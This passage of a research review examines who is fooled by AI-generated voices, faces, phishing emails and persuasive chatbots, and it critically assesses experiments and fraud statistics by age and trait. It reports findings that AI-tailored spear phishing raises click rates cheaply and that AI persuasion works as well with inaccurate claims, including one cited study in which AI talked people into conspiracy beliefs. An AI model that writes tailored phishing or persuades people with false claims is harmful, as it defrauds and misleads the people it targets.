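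In a second experiment, people who were better at recognising emotions from tone of voice were also better at recognising AI speech, even after Herrmann and Cui accounted for hearing and experience with voice assistants. So the difficulty may lie in how the brain processes the melody of speech, though a correlation can't establish that. Herrmann and Cui excluded anyone who used a hearing aid, so the result may not extend to people with disabling hearing loss. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) puts their number at more than 430 million.

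Not every study finds an age gap. Among the video studies that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, one found that older people did worse and three found no relationship with age. Washburn and colleagues point out that these studies weren't designed to compare age groups and that some included few older people, so the null results are weak evidence that age doesn't matter.

Accuracy may not simply fall with age. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites a study in which people aged 13 to 23 could not tell AI-written text from human writing, though the older participants and those at college did somewhat better. If the same pattern holds for faces and voices, teenagers would do worse than people in their twenties, but text may be a poor guide to either.

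### Which kinds of knowledge help

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews three studies in which an education in computing didn't seem to help people detect cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a clone and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time.

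It is less clear how well someone has to know a voice to spot a clone of it. In an experiment described in the 2026 review, participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and correctly recognised it as a clone in only 37% of cases. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that partners and close friends may do better, because people remember voices they know intimately in much more detail. This is a reasonable guess, but the paper's experiments used only unfamiliar voices. The question matters for scams in which a caller imitates a relative, and a frightened parent on a bad line may do worse than volunteers in an experiment.

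In a review of 40 studies published up to the end of 2023, Somoray and colleagues report that people with higher cognitive ability and more analytical thinking are better at detecting videos that imitate real people. People also do better when they are familiar with the person in the video. The review found no apparent difference by gender, education, income or profession. However, only a few of the studies measured thinking style, and those mostly used videos of politicians and celebrities.

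Reasoning skills may help people detect deepfakes by making them doubt what is said, rather than by helping them spot visual flaws. Plohl, Smrke and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Deception*, developed a questionnaire that measures trust in a deepfake's content separately from trust in its presentation, meaning how it looks and sounds. They gave it to 733 people in English, Italian and Slovene. People who scored higher on reflective thinking and media literacy trusted the content less, but not the presentation. People who knew more about deepfakes specifically trusted the presentation slightly less. Older people trusted both more, though they may be more trusting of videos in general, including real ones.

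Reflective people, then, may catch a fake politician because the politician says something improbable. A similar skill helped analytical thinkers with headlines, but spotting improbable statements offers much less protection against a plausible message or a stranger's profile picture. In another study by Plohl and colleagues, 31% to 37% of participants detected deepfakes that were technically good and matched the speaker's known views, compared with 44% to 60% for cruder ones that contradicted those views. The two kinds of deepfake differed in quality and content, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

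### Super-recognisers

Between 1% and 2% of people have an exceptional memory for faces and can recognise someone they met briefly years ago. *Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, tested whether these "super-recognisers" are also better at spotting synthetic faces. They were slightly better. BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not* reports that 36 super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time, compared with 50.7% for 89 motivated controls. Scores within each group varied enough that a randomly chosen control would beat a randomly chosen super-recogniser about a third of the time.

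The researchers had already removed images with obvious flaws (UNSW, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, 2026), so the super-recognisers were probably not relying on artefacts. Dunn and colleagues found that super-recognisers were more likely to call a synthetic face synthetic the more average it was, while controls did not show this pattern. Super-recognisers thus appear to use the same averageness that misleads other people, but to interpret it correctly as a sign that a face is synthetic.

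In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) added a five-minute lesson that pointed out the artefacts in six synthetic faces and then gave participants ten practice faces with feedback. In one experiment people judged single faces, and in another they had to pick the fake from a pair.

| | Super-recognisers | Paid controls |
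|---|---|---|
| Fakes recognised, no training | 41% | 31% |
| Fakes recognised, training | 64% | 51% |
| Sensitivity (d′), no training | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| Sensitivity (d′), training | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Correct choices from pairs, no training | 54% | 42% |
| Correct choices from pairs, training | 64% | 48% |

Without training, super-recognisers performed at chance and controls performed below it. Both groups were biased towards answering "real" to a similar degree, so the super-recognisers did better because they were more sensitive to the difference between real and synthetic faces (measured as d′). Trained participants had a higher d′ and no bias towards "real". However, trained controls still only performed at chance, while trained super-recognisers reached a d′ equivalent to about 64% correct.

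The trained and untrained participants were different people, so the table doesn't show how much any individual improved. Gray and colleagues found no significant difference between super-recognisers and other participants in how much they benefited from training. But the estimated gain was larger for super-recognisers in both experiments, and with 60 to 76 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

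The super-recognisers volunteered without pay, so they might have been more motivated than the paid controls. Gray and colleagues checked this by also testing unpaid volunteers with ordinary face recognition. These volunteers took about as long over each face as the super-recognisers did, but scored no better than the paid controls. Effort alone may not help much in other tests either. Somoray and colleagues describe a study in which paying people for correct answers made no difference to how well they detected deepfake videos.

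Exceptional skill with faces may not carry over to other media. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier study in which super-recognisers were no better than other people at detecting deepfake videos.

Ordinary people might gain more from a different kind of lesson. The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* describes training that teaches people general differences between synthetic and real faces, such as synthetic faces looking less emotional. All participants improved, and the best came close to perfect scores. This suggests that the images contained plenty of information, as GPT-5's writing did in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, and that people mostly needed to learn how to interpret it. But a lesson based on one generator's faces will lose its value if the next generator produces more emotional ones.

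### Confidence

People tend to overestimate their ability to spot deepfakes. Plohl and colleagues cite two experiments with short videos in which participants were right 57.6% and 60.7% of the time but thought they had done better. In their own research, the people who performed worst overestimated themselves the most. They call this an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that people who lack a skill also can't tell that they lack it.

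Luck could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose everyone guesses on 20 videos and expects to get 65% right. The lowest-scoring quarter would average about 36% and the highest-scoring quarter about 64%. The lowest quarter would appear to overestimate itself by 29 points and the highest by only one, although both had the same ability and confidence. To show that less able people are more overconfident, researchers would need to measure ability on one set of videos and overconfidence on another.

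Gray and colleagues note that super-recognisers' confidence was correlated with their accuracy in the study by Dunn and colleagues. But according to BBC Science Focus, participants in that study were generally confident whether or not they did well, so asking people how good they are would be a poor way to find those who need help.

Older people can be overconfident too. In *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, older adults who watched short health videos were confident that they could tell AI-made presenters from real ones, but they showed no systematic method for doing so. One said that a single look was usually enough, and someone who believes that has little reason to check who is giving the medical advice. The study doesn't establish that older people are more overconfident than younger ones.

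## Falling for AI-written phishing and fraud

Phishing messages are fraudulent emails or texts meant to get a click, personal data or money from the recipient. Spear phishing messages are tailored to the recipient. In most of the experiments described so far, participants knew that some of what they saw might be fake. But a phishing email arrives among genuine ones, and nobody asks the recipient to judge it. Researchers can reproduce these conditions by sending harmless imitations to people's own inboxes and recording what they do.

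### From the inbox to the loss

For a scam to work, the recipient has to open the message, believe it or at least not doubt it enough to stop, click or reply, and then hand over data or money. Even then, a bank may block the payment, or a quick report may limit the damage. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, a 2025 investigation, describes an 85-year-old retired doctor who gave his card details in response to an email about unpaid delivery fees. His bank blocked the $200 charge. He would count as a victim in a study of who hands over data, but not in one of who loses money.

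Many people who open a phishing email don't go on to enter their details. Pavlica (2025), a student thesis, analysed a simulated attack on 430 people in which 57% of emails were opened, 46% of links were clicked and 25% of recipients entered their login details. If these are all shares of the same recipients, about four in five of those who opened the email clicked the link, and just over half of those who clicked entered their details.

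Groups can differ in susceptibility at one step of a phishing attack but not at another. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* cites evidence that younger users are more susceptible at early steps, such as opening an email, and older users at later ones, such as visiting the phishing site.

| Out of 1,000 phishing emails | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 600 | 400 |
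| Link clicked | 120 | 80 |
| Details given | 24 | 36 |

A researcher would find the younger group 50% more susceptible by counting clicks, but the older group 50% more susceptible by counting stolen details. Most phishing experiments track nothing after the click, and click rates are a poor guide to losses. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payment, so it used figures from legitimate marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%.

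### Emails tailored by AI

The main test of AI-written spear phishing involved 7,741 employees of a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent AI-tailored emails to people with some personal information online. For comparison, they sent a generic email, written by either an AI or a person, to a random sample of these people and to everyone with no personal information online. A security researcher also wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

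| Type of email | Delivered | Share clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored, written by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, people with public information clicked tailored phishing emails about 1.8 times as often as generic ones (95% interval roughly 1.3 to 2.5). The paper concludes that tailoring nearly triples the click rate, at a cost of about $0.03 an email. The near-tripling overstates the effect of tailoring because 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people with no public information. Those people clicked 3.6% of the generic emails, compared with 5.9% for people with public information, perhaps because more of their accounts were inactive.

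The researchers compared recipients only by how much their software had found out about each person. People with the most public information clicked 6.3% of tailored emails, compared with 12.7% for those with the least. For generic emails, 10 of 183 people clicked in each of these two groups. This gives no sign that people with more public information are warier, though with so few clicks a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the AI made poor use of longer profiles, paraphrasing them and leaving out the concrete details that make a message convincing.

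The researchers had no data on age or other demographics, so their experiment can't show which kinds of people are easiest to fool. The click rates also depend on the setting. The university had warned staff that an exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rates, but it also let the emails past its spam filter. The researchers used small AI models that ran on their own hardware, and the human writer's results suggest that better models would do more damage.

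Heiding and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in 2024, with 101 volunteers recruited mainly around university campuses. A control email based on ordinary spam drew clicks from 12% of recipients, while AI-tailored emails and emails written by human experts each drew clicks from 54%. About 40% of people who received an AI-tailored email said the personal details made them trust it.

The gap between 54% here and 10% at the German university is not evidence that students are more gullible than staff. Each group here had about 25 people, so the 95% interval for the 54% runs from about 35% to 71%. The volunteers had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and told the researchers their field of work, so they expected messages about their interests. The AI model was also more capable than the one in the German study. Click rates vary widely even without AI. In *A meta-analysis of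 field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, Sommestad and Karlzén found an average of 21% across 48 papers.

In a trial that Reuters ran with Heiding, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on an AI-written phishing email. Allowing for chance, the true rate for such people could be from about 6% to 18%. The trial had no younger comparison group, so it can't show that older people are easier to fool. Comparisons with other groups aren't informative either, because the messages and the ways of recruiting people were different. The 11% rate is higher than the 5.8% that Reuters reports for employees who were sent simulated phishing emails by clients of the security company Proofpoint, but much lower than the rate among Heiding's campus volunteers.

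### Job role and security expertise

Workplace tests suggest that seniority and technical work don't reliably protect people from phishing. *Human factors in phishing* (Öner, Çetin and Savaş, 2025) analysed the responses of 8,102 employees at a large European financial organisation that sent its staff unannounced phishing emails every month for two years. Men were less susceptible than women, and higher-level employees often failed to report the emails. Failing to report is a separate weakness from clicking, because a manager who recognises a scam and deletes it is safe, but the security team can't warn other staff about it.

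IT staff in Pavlica's simulation were not significantly more resistant than their colleagues. This is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because the simulation could easily have missed a moderate advantage. If a tenth of the 430 people worked in IT, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if IT staff gave away their details about 18 percentage points less often than everyone else, or about a third as often.

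Comparisons between departments can also mislead. In a 2024 test at the German university, 5.3% of scientific staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked. But the scientific staff received a fake password reset for their email accounts, while the others received a message about personnel matters, so the messages alone could explain the difference.

### Do older people click more?

The evidence on age comes mostly from phishing research that wasn't designed to test AI. Some of it should still apply to AI-written phishing, since the AI-written and human-written generic emails in the German experiment drew similar numbers of clicks. But fluent AI removes spelling mistakes, a standard warning sign, so people who detect phishing largely by noticing bad English will lose some of their advantage. The sender's address, the most common reason for suspicion among Heiding's volunteers, may remain useful for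 longer.

Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested the same people in their own inboxes and in a laboratory task. Adapting a method from Lin, Oliveira and others, they sent 182 adults aged 18 to 90 two simulated phishing emails a day for 30 days. The participants did not know these emails were part of the study. In the laboratory task, they rated how suspicious 40 other emails were, half of them phishing.

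Older participants did worse on both tests. In the rating task, sensitivity was about 0.4 lower (95% interval 0.2 to 0.6) for participants who were 50 years older. This is the opposite of the result for news headlines, perhaps because knowledge of the world does little to help people spot a false sender's address.

The inbox result is harder to interpret because the combined score can't show at which step age made a difference. Participants got one point if they opened any emails, one if they clicked any links and one if they submitted any information. Someone who opened every email but never clicked a link would score one out of three, although opening an email is usually harmless.

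Performance on the two tests was only weakly correlated (−0.21), so skill in the rating task accounted for about 4% of the variation in inbox scores. This may be partly because a score from zero to three is a crude measure, but people may also be less careful when nobody has asked them to look for phishing.

Another recent comparison, *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026), found no age difference. It tested how well 106 students and 108 older adults, who were 70 on average, could tell genuine emails from scams. The two groups performed similarly, both before and after some of them received a short lesson. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so chance is not the most likely explanation. Recruitment may explain the result instead, since the older participants came from Prolific, whose older members are unusual for their age.

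Earlier field experiments have not consistently found that vulnerability increases with age, although Pehlivanoglu and colleagues say they have and describe only the laboratory results as mixed. Öner and colleagues found older employees more susceptible, and the review of phishing in organisations cites similar results from several companies, but it also cites one study of users at privacy technology companies that found no such pattern. Dark Reading's *Study Finds Young People Most Susceptible To Phishing Attacks* (2010) reports a field test of 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University in which those aged 18 to 25 were the most vulnerable. At a university, people of that age are mostly students and older people are mostly staff, so the difference may have had as much to do with role as with age.

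On balance, the evidence suggests that older people are somewhat easier to phish, at least when they haven't been warned about it. But workplace studies provide little evidence about people in their eighties, because few are still employed.

People's own sense of their risk is unlikely to help much. Alberts and colleagues cite research in which people of all ages overestimated their ability to detect phishing. In another study they cite, participants' confidence matched their accuracy for genuine emails but was too high for phishing ones.

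### Who reports fraud and who loses most

Official figures show a large age difference in losses and a much smaller one in complaints. Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,266 of the more than one million complaints that the FBI received about internet crime in 2025. They lost $7.75 billion, about 37% of the total according to CyberScoop. They filed about a fifth of the complaints and are nearly a quarter of the population, so they didn't complain disproportionately often, although some people who complain don't give their age. Their average loss was $38,500, while everyone else's works out at about $16,000 or a little less.

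Very large losses pull that average up. According to HousingWire, more than 12,400 of the older complainants lost over $100,000 each, and investment fraud accounted for $3.52 billion of older people's losses. Investment fraud often involves weeks of contact and repeated payments, so a test of who clicks on an email may be a poor way to predict who falls for such fraud.

The losses of typical victims differ less. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports from Federal Trade Commission (FTC) data that the median reported loss in 2024 was $1,000 for people in their seventies and about $417 for people in their twenties. Both sets of figures cover all scams, whether or not the criminals used AI.

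The same type of data can seem to show that young people are easier to defraud. Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* charts fraud reports that people in Illinois made to the FTC in 2025. Among people who filed a report, 41.5% of those aged 19 and under had lost money, compared with 16.0% of those aged 80 and over. The median loss was $129 for the younger group and $1,500 for the older group.

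These percentages don't support the chart's title, because they describe only people who filed a report. An 80-year-old who spots a scam may report it as a public duty, while a teenager who spots one probably deletes it. If so, failed scams will make up a larger share of older people's reports, and the percentages would differ even if both groups were equally easy to fool.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in susceptibility. *Top Ten Scams of 2025* reports that people aged 26 to 35 were the fifth most common age group among those who complained to Fraud.org in 2024 and the second most common in 2025. They are unlikely to have become that much more gullible in a year, but they may have encountered more scams or become more willing to complain.

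Many victims never report fraud. Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* gives an FTC estimate of what Americans over 60 may actually have lost, and its upper figure is more than ten times the losses they reported to the FBI for 2025. Because so much fraud goes unreported, even a modest difference between age groups in willingness to report could change which groups appear to be victimized most.

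### Explaining the age differences

The simplest explanation for older people's larger losses is that they tend to have more savings to steal. But wealth wouldn't make someone worse at recognising a phishing email. Differences in wealth also make dollar amounts a poor measure of harm, since losing $300 may be worse for a 20-year-old with no savings than losing $1,000 is for a comfortable pensioner.

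Cognitive decline could explain why some older people are worse at detecting phishing. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that older people with weaker working memory, the ability to briefly hold and use information, did worse on both phishing tests, but only if they carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. All participants over 55 had passed a screening test for normal cognition, so the result might reflect very early effects of the disease.

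That finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Only 46 participants carried the variant, the researchers examined seven cognitive abilities, and the results barely reached significance (p = 0.036 and 0.042). The pattern appeared in both tests, but the same people took both, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

Older people may also be more trusting. Alberts and colleagues cite studies in which older adults rated strangers' faces as more trustworthy than young adults did. But a general tendency to trust is a response bias, so it can't fully explain the lower sensitivity that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found in the laboratory.

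Alternatively, the difference may come from experience rather than ageing. *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults* describes an earlier study in which people aged 18 to 25 were less suspicious of phishing than other age groups. Differences in education, experience with phishing and the internet, and perceived financial risk largely explained the effect of age. If familiarity with the internet protects people, those who grew up with it may still be hard to fool at 75.

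Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for computer literacy, and the age difference remained. But scores on their literacy test averaged 0.95, apparently close to the maximum, so the test can't have separated skilled users from average ones very well. A study that compares people of different ages at one time also can't distinguish the effects of getting older from those of being born earlier. Repeating the same test on each new generation of 70-year-olds would help separate the two.

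Isolation may matter most at the later steps of a scam. The Conversation's *Are older adults more vulnerable to scams* lists loneliness and lack of support among the factors that make deception more likely to succeed. A person who lives alone may recognise phishing as well as anyone but have nobody nearby to question a bank transfer. Scams could also cause isolation, since people who have lost money to one may withdraw from others out of shame.

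These explanations suggest different remedies. Clearer warnings might help if the problem is poor detection. A delay on large transfers would also protect people who believe the scammer completely.

### Phone calls and cloned voices

Phone scams are especially costly for the older people who fall for them. The median loss older Americans reported to the FTC was $2,210 for scams that began with a call and $650 for those that began on social media, according to Fox Business. The figure for calls includes those with and without cloned voices, so it doesn't measure how much voice cloning adds to the losses.

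Older people may be more vulnerable to cloned voices, since they were worse at recognising synthetic speech in the listening experiments described earlier. But those experiments did not include requests for money, and in a real scam call fear may affect a 40-year-old's judgement as much as a 75-year-old's.

Researchers could test who falls for voice-cloning scams, as they test who clicks on phishing emails, by phoning people in a relative's cloned voice and asking for money, but this would be hard to justify ethically. Complaint records are a poor substitute because scammers choose whom to call. If they mostly call grandparents, most victims will be grandparents, even if younger people would have been just as likely to pay.

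## Changing one's mind after talking with an AI

Unlike paying a fraudster, changing one's mind after talking with an AI may not be a mistake. It is sensible if the AI gave good reasons. Persuasion experiments measure how far people's views move, but only some also check whether the AI's arguments were true.

### How far an average conversation moves people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between LLMs and human persuaders, with 17,422 participants. The LLMs were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point, and probably no more than about two. AI could still change people's opinions substantially, because this result measures only the difference between AI and human persuaders,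 which would be zero if both moved opinion by ten points.

The result also comes from older technology. The search ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote the AI's message in five of those seven.

Newer models are much more persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite debaters and ordinary members of the public. Relative to a neutral chat, AI moved UK adults' opinions by 13.9 points, while ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7. Much of AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to replies of human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

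These are immediate effects on paid participants, whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Among those who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Some changes of mind last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 16.8 points in one experiment and 12.3 in another, compared with people who chatted with the AI about something else. The researchers detected no fading two months after the first experiment. This follow-up was shorter than the UK study's, but the change may also have lasted longer because the AI answered each person's own reasons for a factual belief, rather than trying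 to shift their support for a policy.

### Do different groups move together?

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) argues that when groups with very different opinions receive the same information, their opinions shift in the same direction and by about the same amount. An argument for immigration, for example, makes both supporters and opponents slightly more favourable, so the two groups still disagree. The book covers 23 survey experiments on subjects such as gun control, free trade and the minimum wage.

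Coppock argues against the theory that people twist unwelcome evidence until it strengthens what they already believe. A well-known 1979 experiment seemed to show this backlash, but it relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed. Coppock argues that the evidence for backlash comes from weak research designs and that better designs reverse the conclusion. He concedes that it would be far too broad to say that persuasion always moves everyone in the same direction by about the same amount.

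Experiments suggest that talking with an AI can move people toward a position they had opposed. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed their assigned position supported it after talking with AI. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations shifted opinions even when the AI had no explicit instructions to persuade. In the condition with the largest shift, the opinions of people who began opposed also shifted.

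One reason to expect that some people are consistently easier for AI to persuade is that how much evidence sways people depends on how far they trust its source. Two people can hear the same statistic from a chatbot, and one may accept it while the other assumes the chatbot made it up. If people differ consistently in how far they trust AI, the same people should change their minds more in each conversation. These differences could be large even if men and women, or Democrats and Republicans, change their minds by the same amount on average, because each of those groups contains both trusting and distrustful people.

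The two views are easier to reconcile than they appear. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true and another thinks it is 80% likely. An AI then gives them evidence that is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, doubles the odds for both of them. The first person goes from 20% to 33% and the second from 80% to 89%, so both rise by similar amounts. Someone who suspects that the AI would have said the same thing either way should give the evidence less weight, which makes the change smaller but doesn't reverse it. If they multiply the odds by 1.3 instead of 2, they go from 20% to only about 25%.

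So the disagreement is partly about how much people differ in the weight they give to an AI's evidence, and whether those differences are related to anything researchers can measure in advance.

### Trust, strength of belief and demographics

Participants in the conspiracy experiments described a theory they believed, gave their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with what they knew was an AI. Costello and colleagues tested whether the conversation changed the minds of the people who seemed hardest to persuade.

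| Participants | Fall in belief (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, first experiment | 16.8 | 13.8 to 19.7 |
| Everyone, second experiment | 12.3 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Believed in fraud in the 2020 US election | 10.6 | 5.5 to 15.7 |
| Believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | 11.8 | 7.0 to 16.6 |
| Top tenth for belief in conspiracies generally | 9.1 | 2.7 to 15.4 |
| Rated the theory most important to their worldview | 5.8 | 0.3 to 11.4 |

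Every group moved in the direction of the evidence, as Coppock would predict. The effect was smaller for people who considered the theory more important to their worldview, but its size at the top of that scale is uncertain, since a second method of analysis put the typical effect there at 9.7 points instead of 5.8. The effect also varied with how strongly people initially believed the theory, though accounting for this explained only an extra 0.2% of the variation in the results.

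The researchers also tested age, race, gender, education, religiosity, political orientation, political extremism, trust in institutions, and familiarity with, use of and trust in generative AI. When they put all these traits into one model, only trust in AI and trust in institutions consistently made a difference, with people who had more of either changing their beliefs more. Belief still typically fell by about 9.8 points among people with minimal trust in AI, so distrust seems to have reduced the effect by perhaps a third.

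*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) notes that Lin and colleagues also found in election experiments that AI persuades people less when they distrust it. Trust in AI is therefore the best-supported moderator of AI persuasion so far.

The results for age, education and politics are less conclusive. Judging by the precision of the average effects, the two conspiracy experiments together had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points (more than a third of the average effect) between two groups of equal size. This is decent evidence that Democrats and Republicans, or graduates and non-graduates, don't differ enormously, but the experiments would usually have missed a gap of two or three points.

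The effect of age is particularly unclear. In a later analysis that allowed for more complicated patterns, age ranked as the most important moderator in the first experiment and the third most important in the second, but this ranking doesn't show which ages changed their minds more or by how much. The same analysis estimated effects from 6.6 to 20.5 points for people with different combinations of traits. Some of that range is probably noise, but a statistical test indicated that at least part of it was real. Coppock's claim that people move in the same direction holds up well here, but his claim that they move by similar amounts looks too strong for individuals.

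The effect of political knowledge is harder to assess because Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether it changed AI's lead over human persuaders, not how much AI persuaded people in total. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 among those who knew more (the 75th). But if AI moves one group by 20 points and human persuaders move it by 14, the lead is 6 points, the same as in a group that AI moves by 10 and humans move by 4. For the same reason, the lack of a clear age or education effect on AI's lead is weak evidence about who is easiest to persuade.

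### Accurate and inaccurate arguments

In the conspiracy experiments, being easy to persuade was mostly an advantage, because most of the participants who changed their minds least were holding on to false beliefs. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and the AI did not detectably reduce their belief. There were very few of these participants, but the difference between them and everyone else was statistically significant.

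People may still be poor at recognising when an AI is misleading them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of inaccurate claims was also almost unrelated to participants' sense that the AI had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They cite later work by Costello and others in which AI talked people into conspiracy beliefs. People who trust AI may therefore be easier for it to persuade, whether it is right or wrong.

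A study that uses only accurate arguments can't distinguish good judgement from a general readiness to agree. Suppose Clara moves 15 points towards any argument an AI makes, while David moves 10 points towards accurate arguments and 2 towards false ones. Clara would seem more open to evidence than David in a study with only accurate arguments, and more gullible in one with only false arguments. A study would need both kinds to show that David is better at telling accurate arguments from false ones.

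### Personality and self-reported change

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for individual differences. In the Talk2AI project, 770 Italians aged 18 to 69 talked with one of four LLMs once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and kept the same topic throughout. After each session, they rated how much the conversation had changed their views.

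People reported changing their opinions more if they trusted LLMs more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or had a higher need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking). Trust in LLMs was the strongest predictor. Enjoying thinking did not appear to protect people from persuasion, perhaps because those who enjoy it pay more attention to arguments. Age mattered for several of the project's other measures but was not a key predictor of opinion change.

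A statistical model using traits and features of the conversations predicted the ratings with an R² of 0.34. R² compares a model's errors with the errors from guessing the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) ÷ (sum of squared errors of the average)

An R² of 0 means that a model predicts no better than guessing the average, and an R² of 1 means that its predictions are perfect. A value of 0.34 means that the model's squared error was 34% lower than it would be from guessing the average. That guess would typically miss a person's rating by about 31 points on the 100-point slider, while the model typically missed by about 25. This is a real improvement, but it would be of limited use for picking out vulnerable individuals.

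The true figure may be lower. Each participant appears in the data four times, so unless the researchers kept each person's sessions together when testing the model, it could have partly learned to recognise individuals. In a different kind of model, the measured features explained only 17% of the variation. Allowing each person their own usual level of reported change raised this to 55%. People were therefore fairly consistent from week to week, in ways the questionnaires mostly did not capture.

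This consistency is the study's best evidence for stable individual differences, but it may partly reflect how people use sliders. Some people give high ratings to everything, and an agreeable person may say out of politeness that a conversation influenced them. Carrillo and colleagues say that the rating measures feeling influenced more than a lasting change of belief. Participants' conviction in their original arguments mostly stayed near its starting level.

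The project also had no control group that skipped the persuasive conversations, so it can't show how much the AI changed anyone's mind. The word "only" in the paper's title goes well beyond the evidence. Distrustful people reported little change, but this doesn't show that AI can't persuade them. AI did persuade distrustful people in the conspiracy experiments, which had a control group.

Even if trust predicted persuasion perfectly, that wouldn't show that trust causes it. Participants answered the trust questions before every session, so a convincing conversation in the first week could have raised their trust by the second. Another factor, such as good experiences with chatbots at work, could also make people both more trusting and more willing to report that an AI influenced them. The conspiracy experiments have a milder version of this problem. They assigned the conversation at random,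 so the conversation caused the fall in belief, but they didn't randomize trust. A campaign that made people more suspicious of AI might therefore reduce persuasion by less than the gap between trusting and distrustful people suggests.

### Knowledge of AI and experience of using it

Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, tested whether people who know a lot about AI are harder to persuade with it. In their study, 813 people in China discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek. Their average attitude score rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Because everyone talked with the chatbot, the study can't separate the effect of the conversation from other causes, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

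Among the 556 participants who were most sceptical of such food, knowledge of AI and experience of using it were associated with attitude change in opposite directions. The table shows the difference associated with each extra point on a seven-point scale. Participants used these scales to rate themselves, except on trust, where they rated scientists.

| Trait among sceptics | Difference in starting attitude | Difference in gain | 95% interval for the gain |
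|---|---|---|---|
| AI knowledge | −0.52 | +0.17 | 0.01 to 0.33 |
| AI experience | +0.64 | −0.22 | −0.38 to −0.06 |
| Trust in science | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.12 to 0.06 |

Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI makes people trust it more, while using it often teaches them about its mistakes. This is plausible, but the starting attitudes suggest a simpler explanation. Sceptics who knew more about AI began with a worse opinion of genetically modified food and improved their opinion more, while those with more experience of AI began with a better opinion and improved it less. In both cases, the conversation closed about a third of the initial gap. This would happen if everyone heard similar information and moved towards a similar position, even if neither knowledge nor experience affected how people respond to AI.

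The less sceptical participants show the same pattern. Those with more AI knowledge, more AI experience or more trust in science began with a better opinion of the food, and their opinions appear to have improved less, although only the result for trust was statistically significant. People who already favoured the food had less room to move up the scale.

The opposite signs for knowledge and experience may also be partly a statistical artefact. People who know more about AI have probably used it more, and when a model includes two overlapping measures, overestimating one tends to go with underestimating the other. The interval for knowledge only just excludes zero. A stronger test would include people who don't talk with the chatbot and compare more and less knowledgeable people who start with the same attitude.

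The effect of trust also varies. In the American conspiracy experiments, people who trusted institutions more were persuaded more. But among Chinese participants who were already fairly favourable to genetically modified food, those who trusted science more were persuaded less. They may have already accepted the scientific case for it, leaving the chatbot little to add.

### Is being persuadable one trait?

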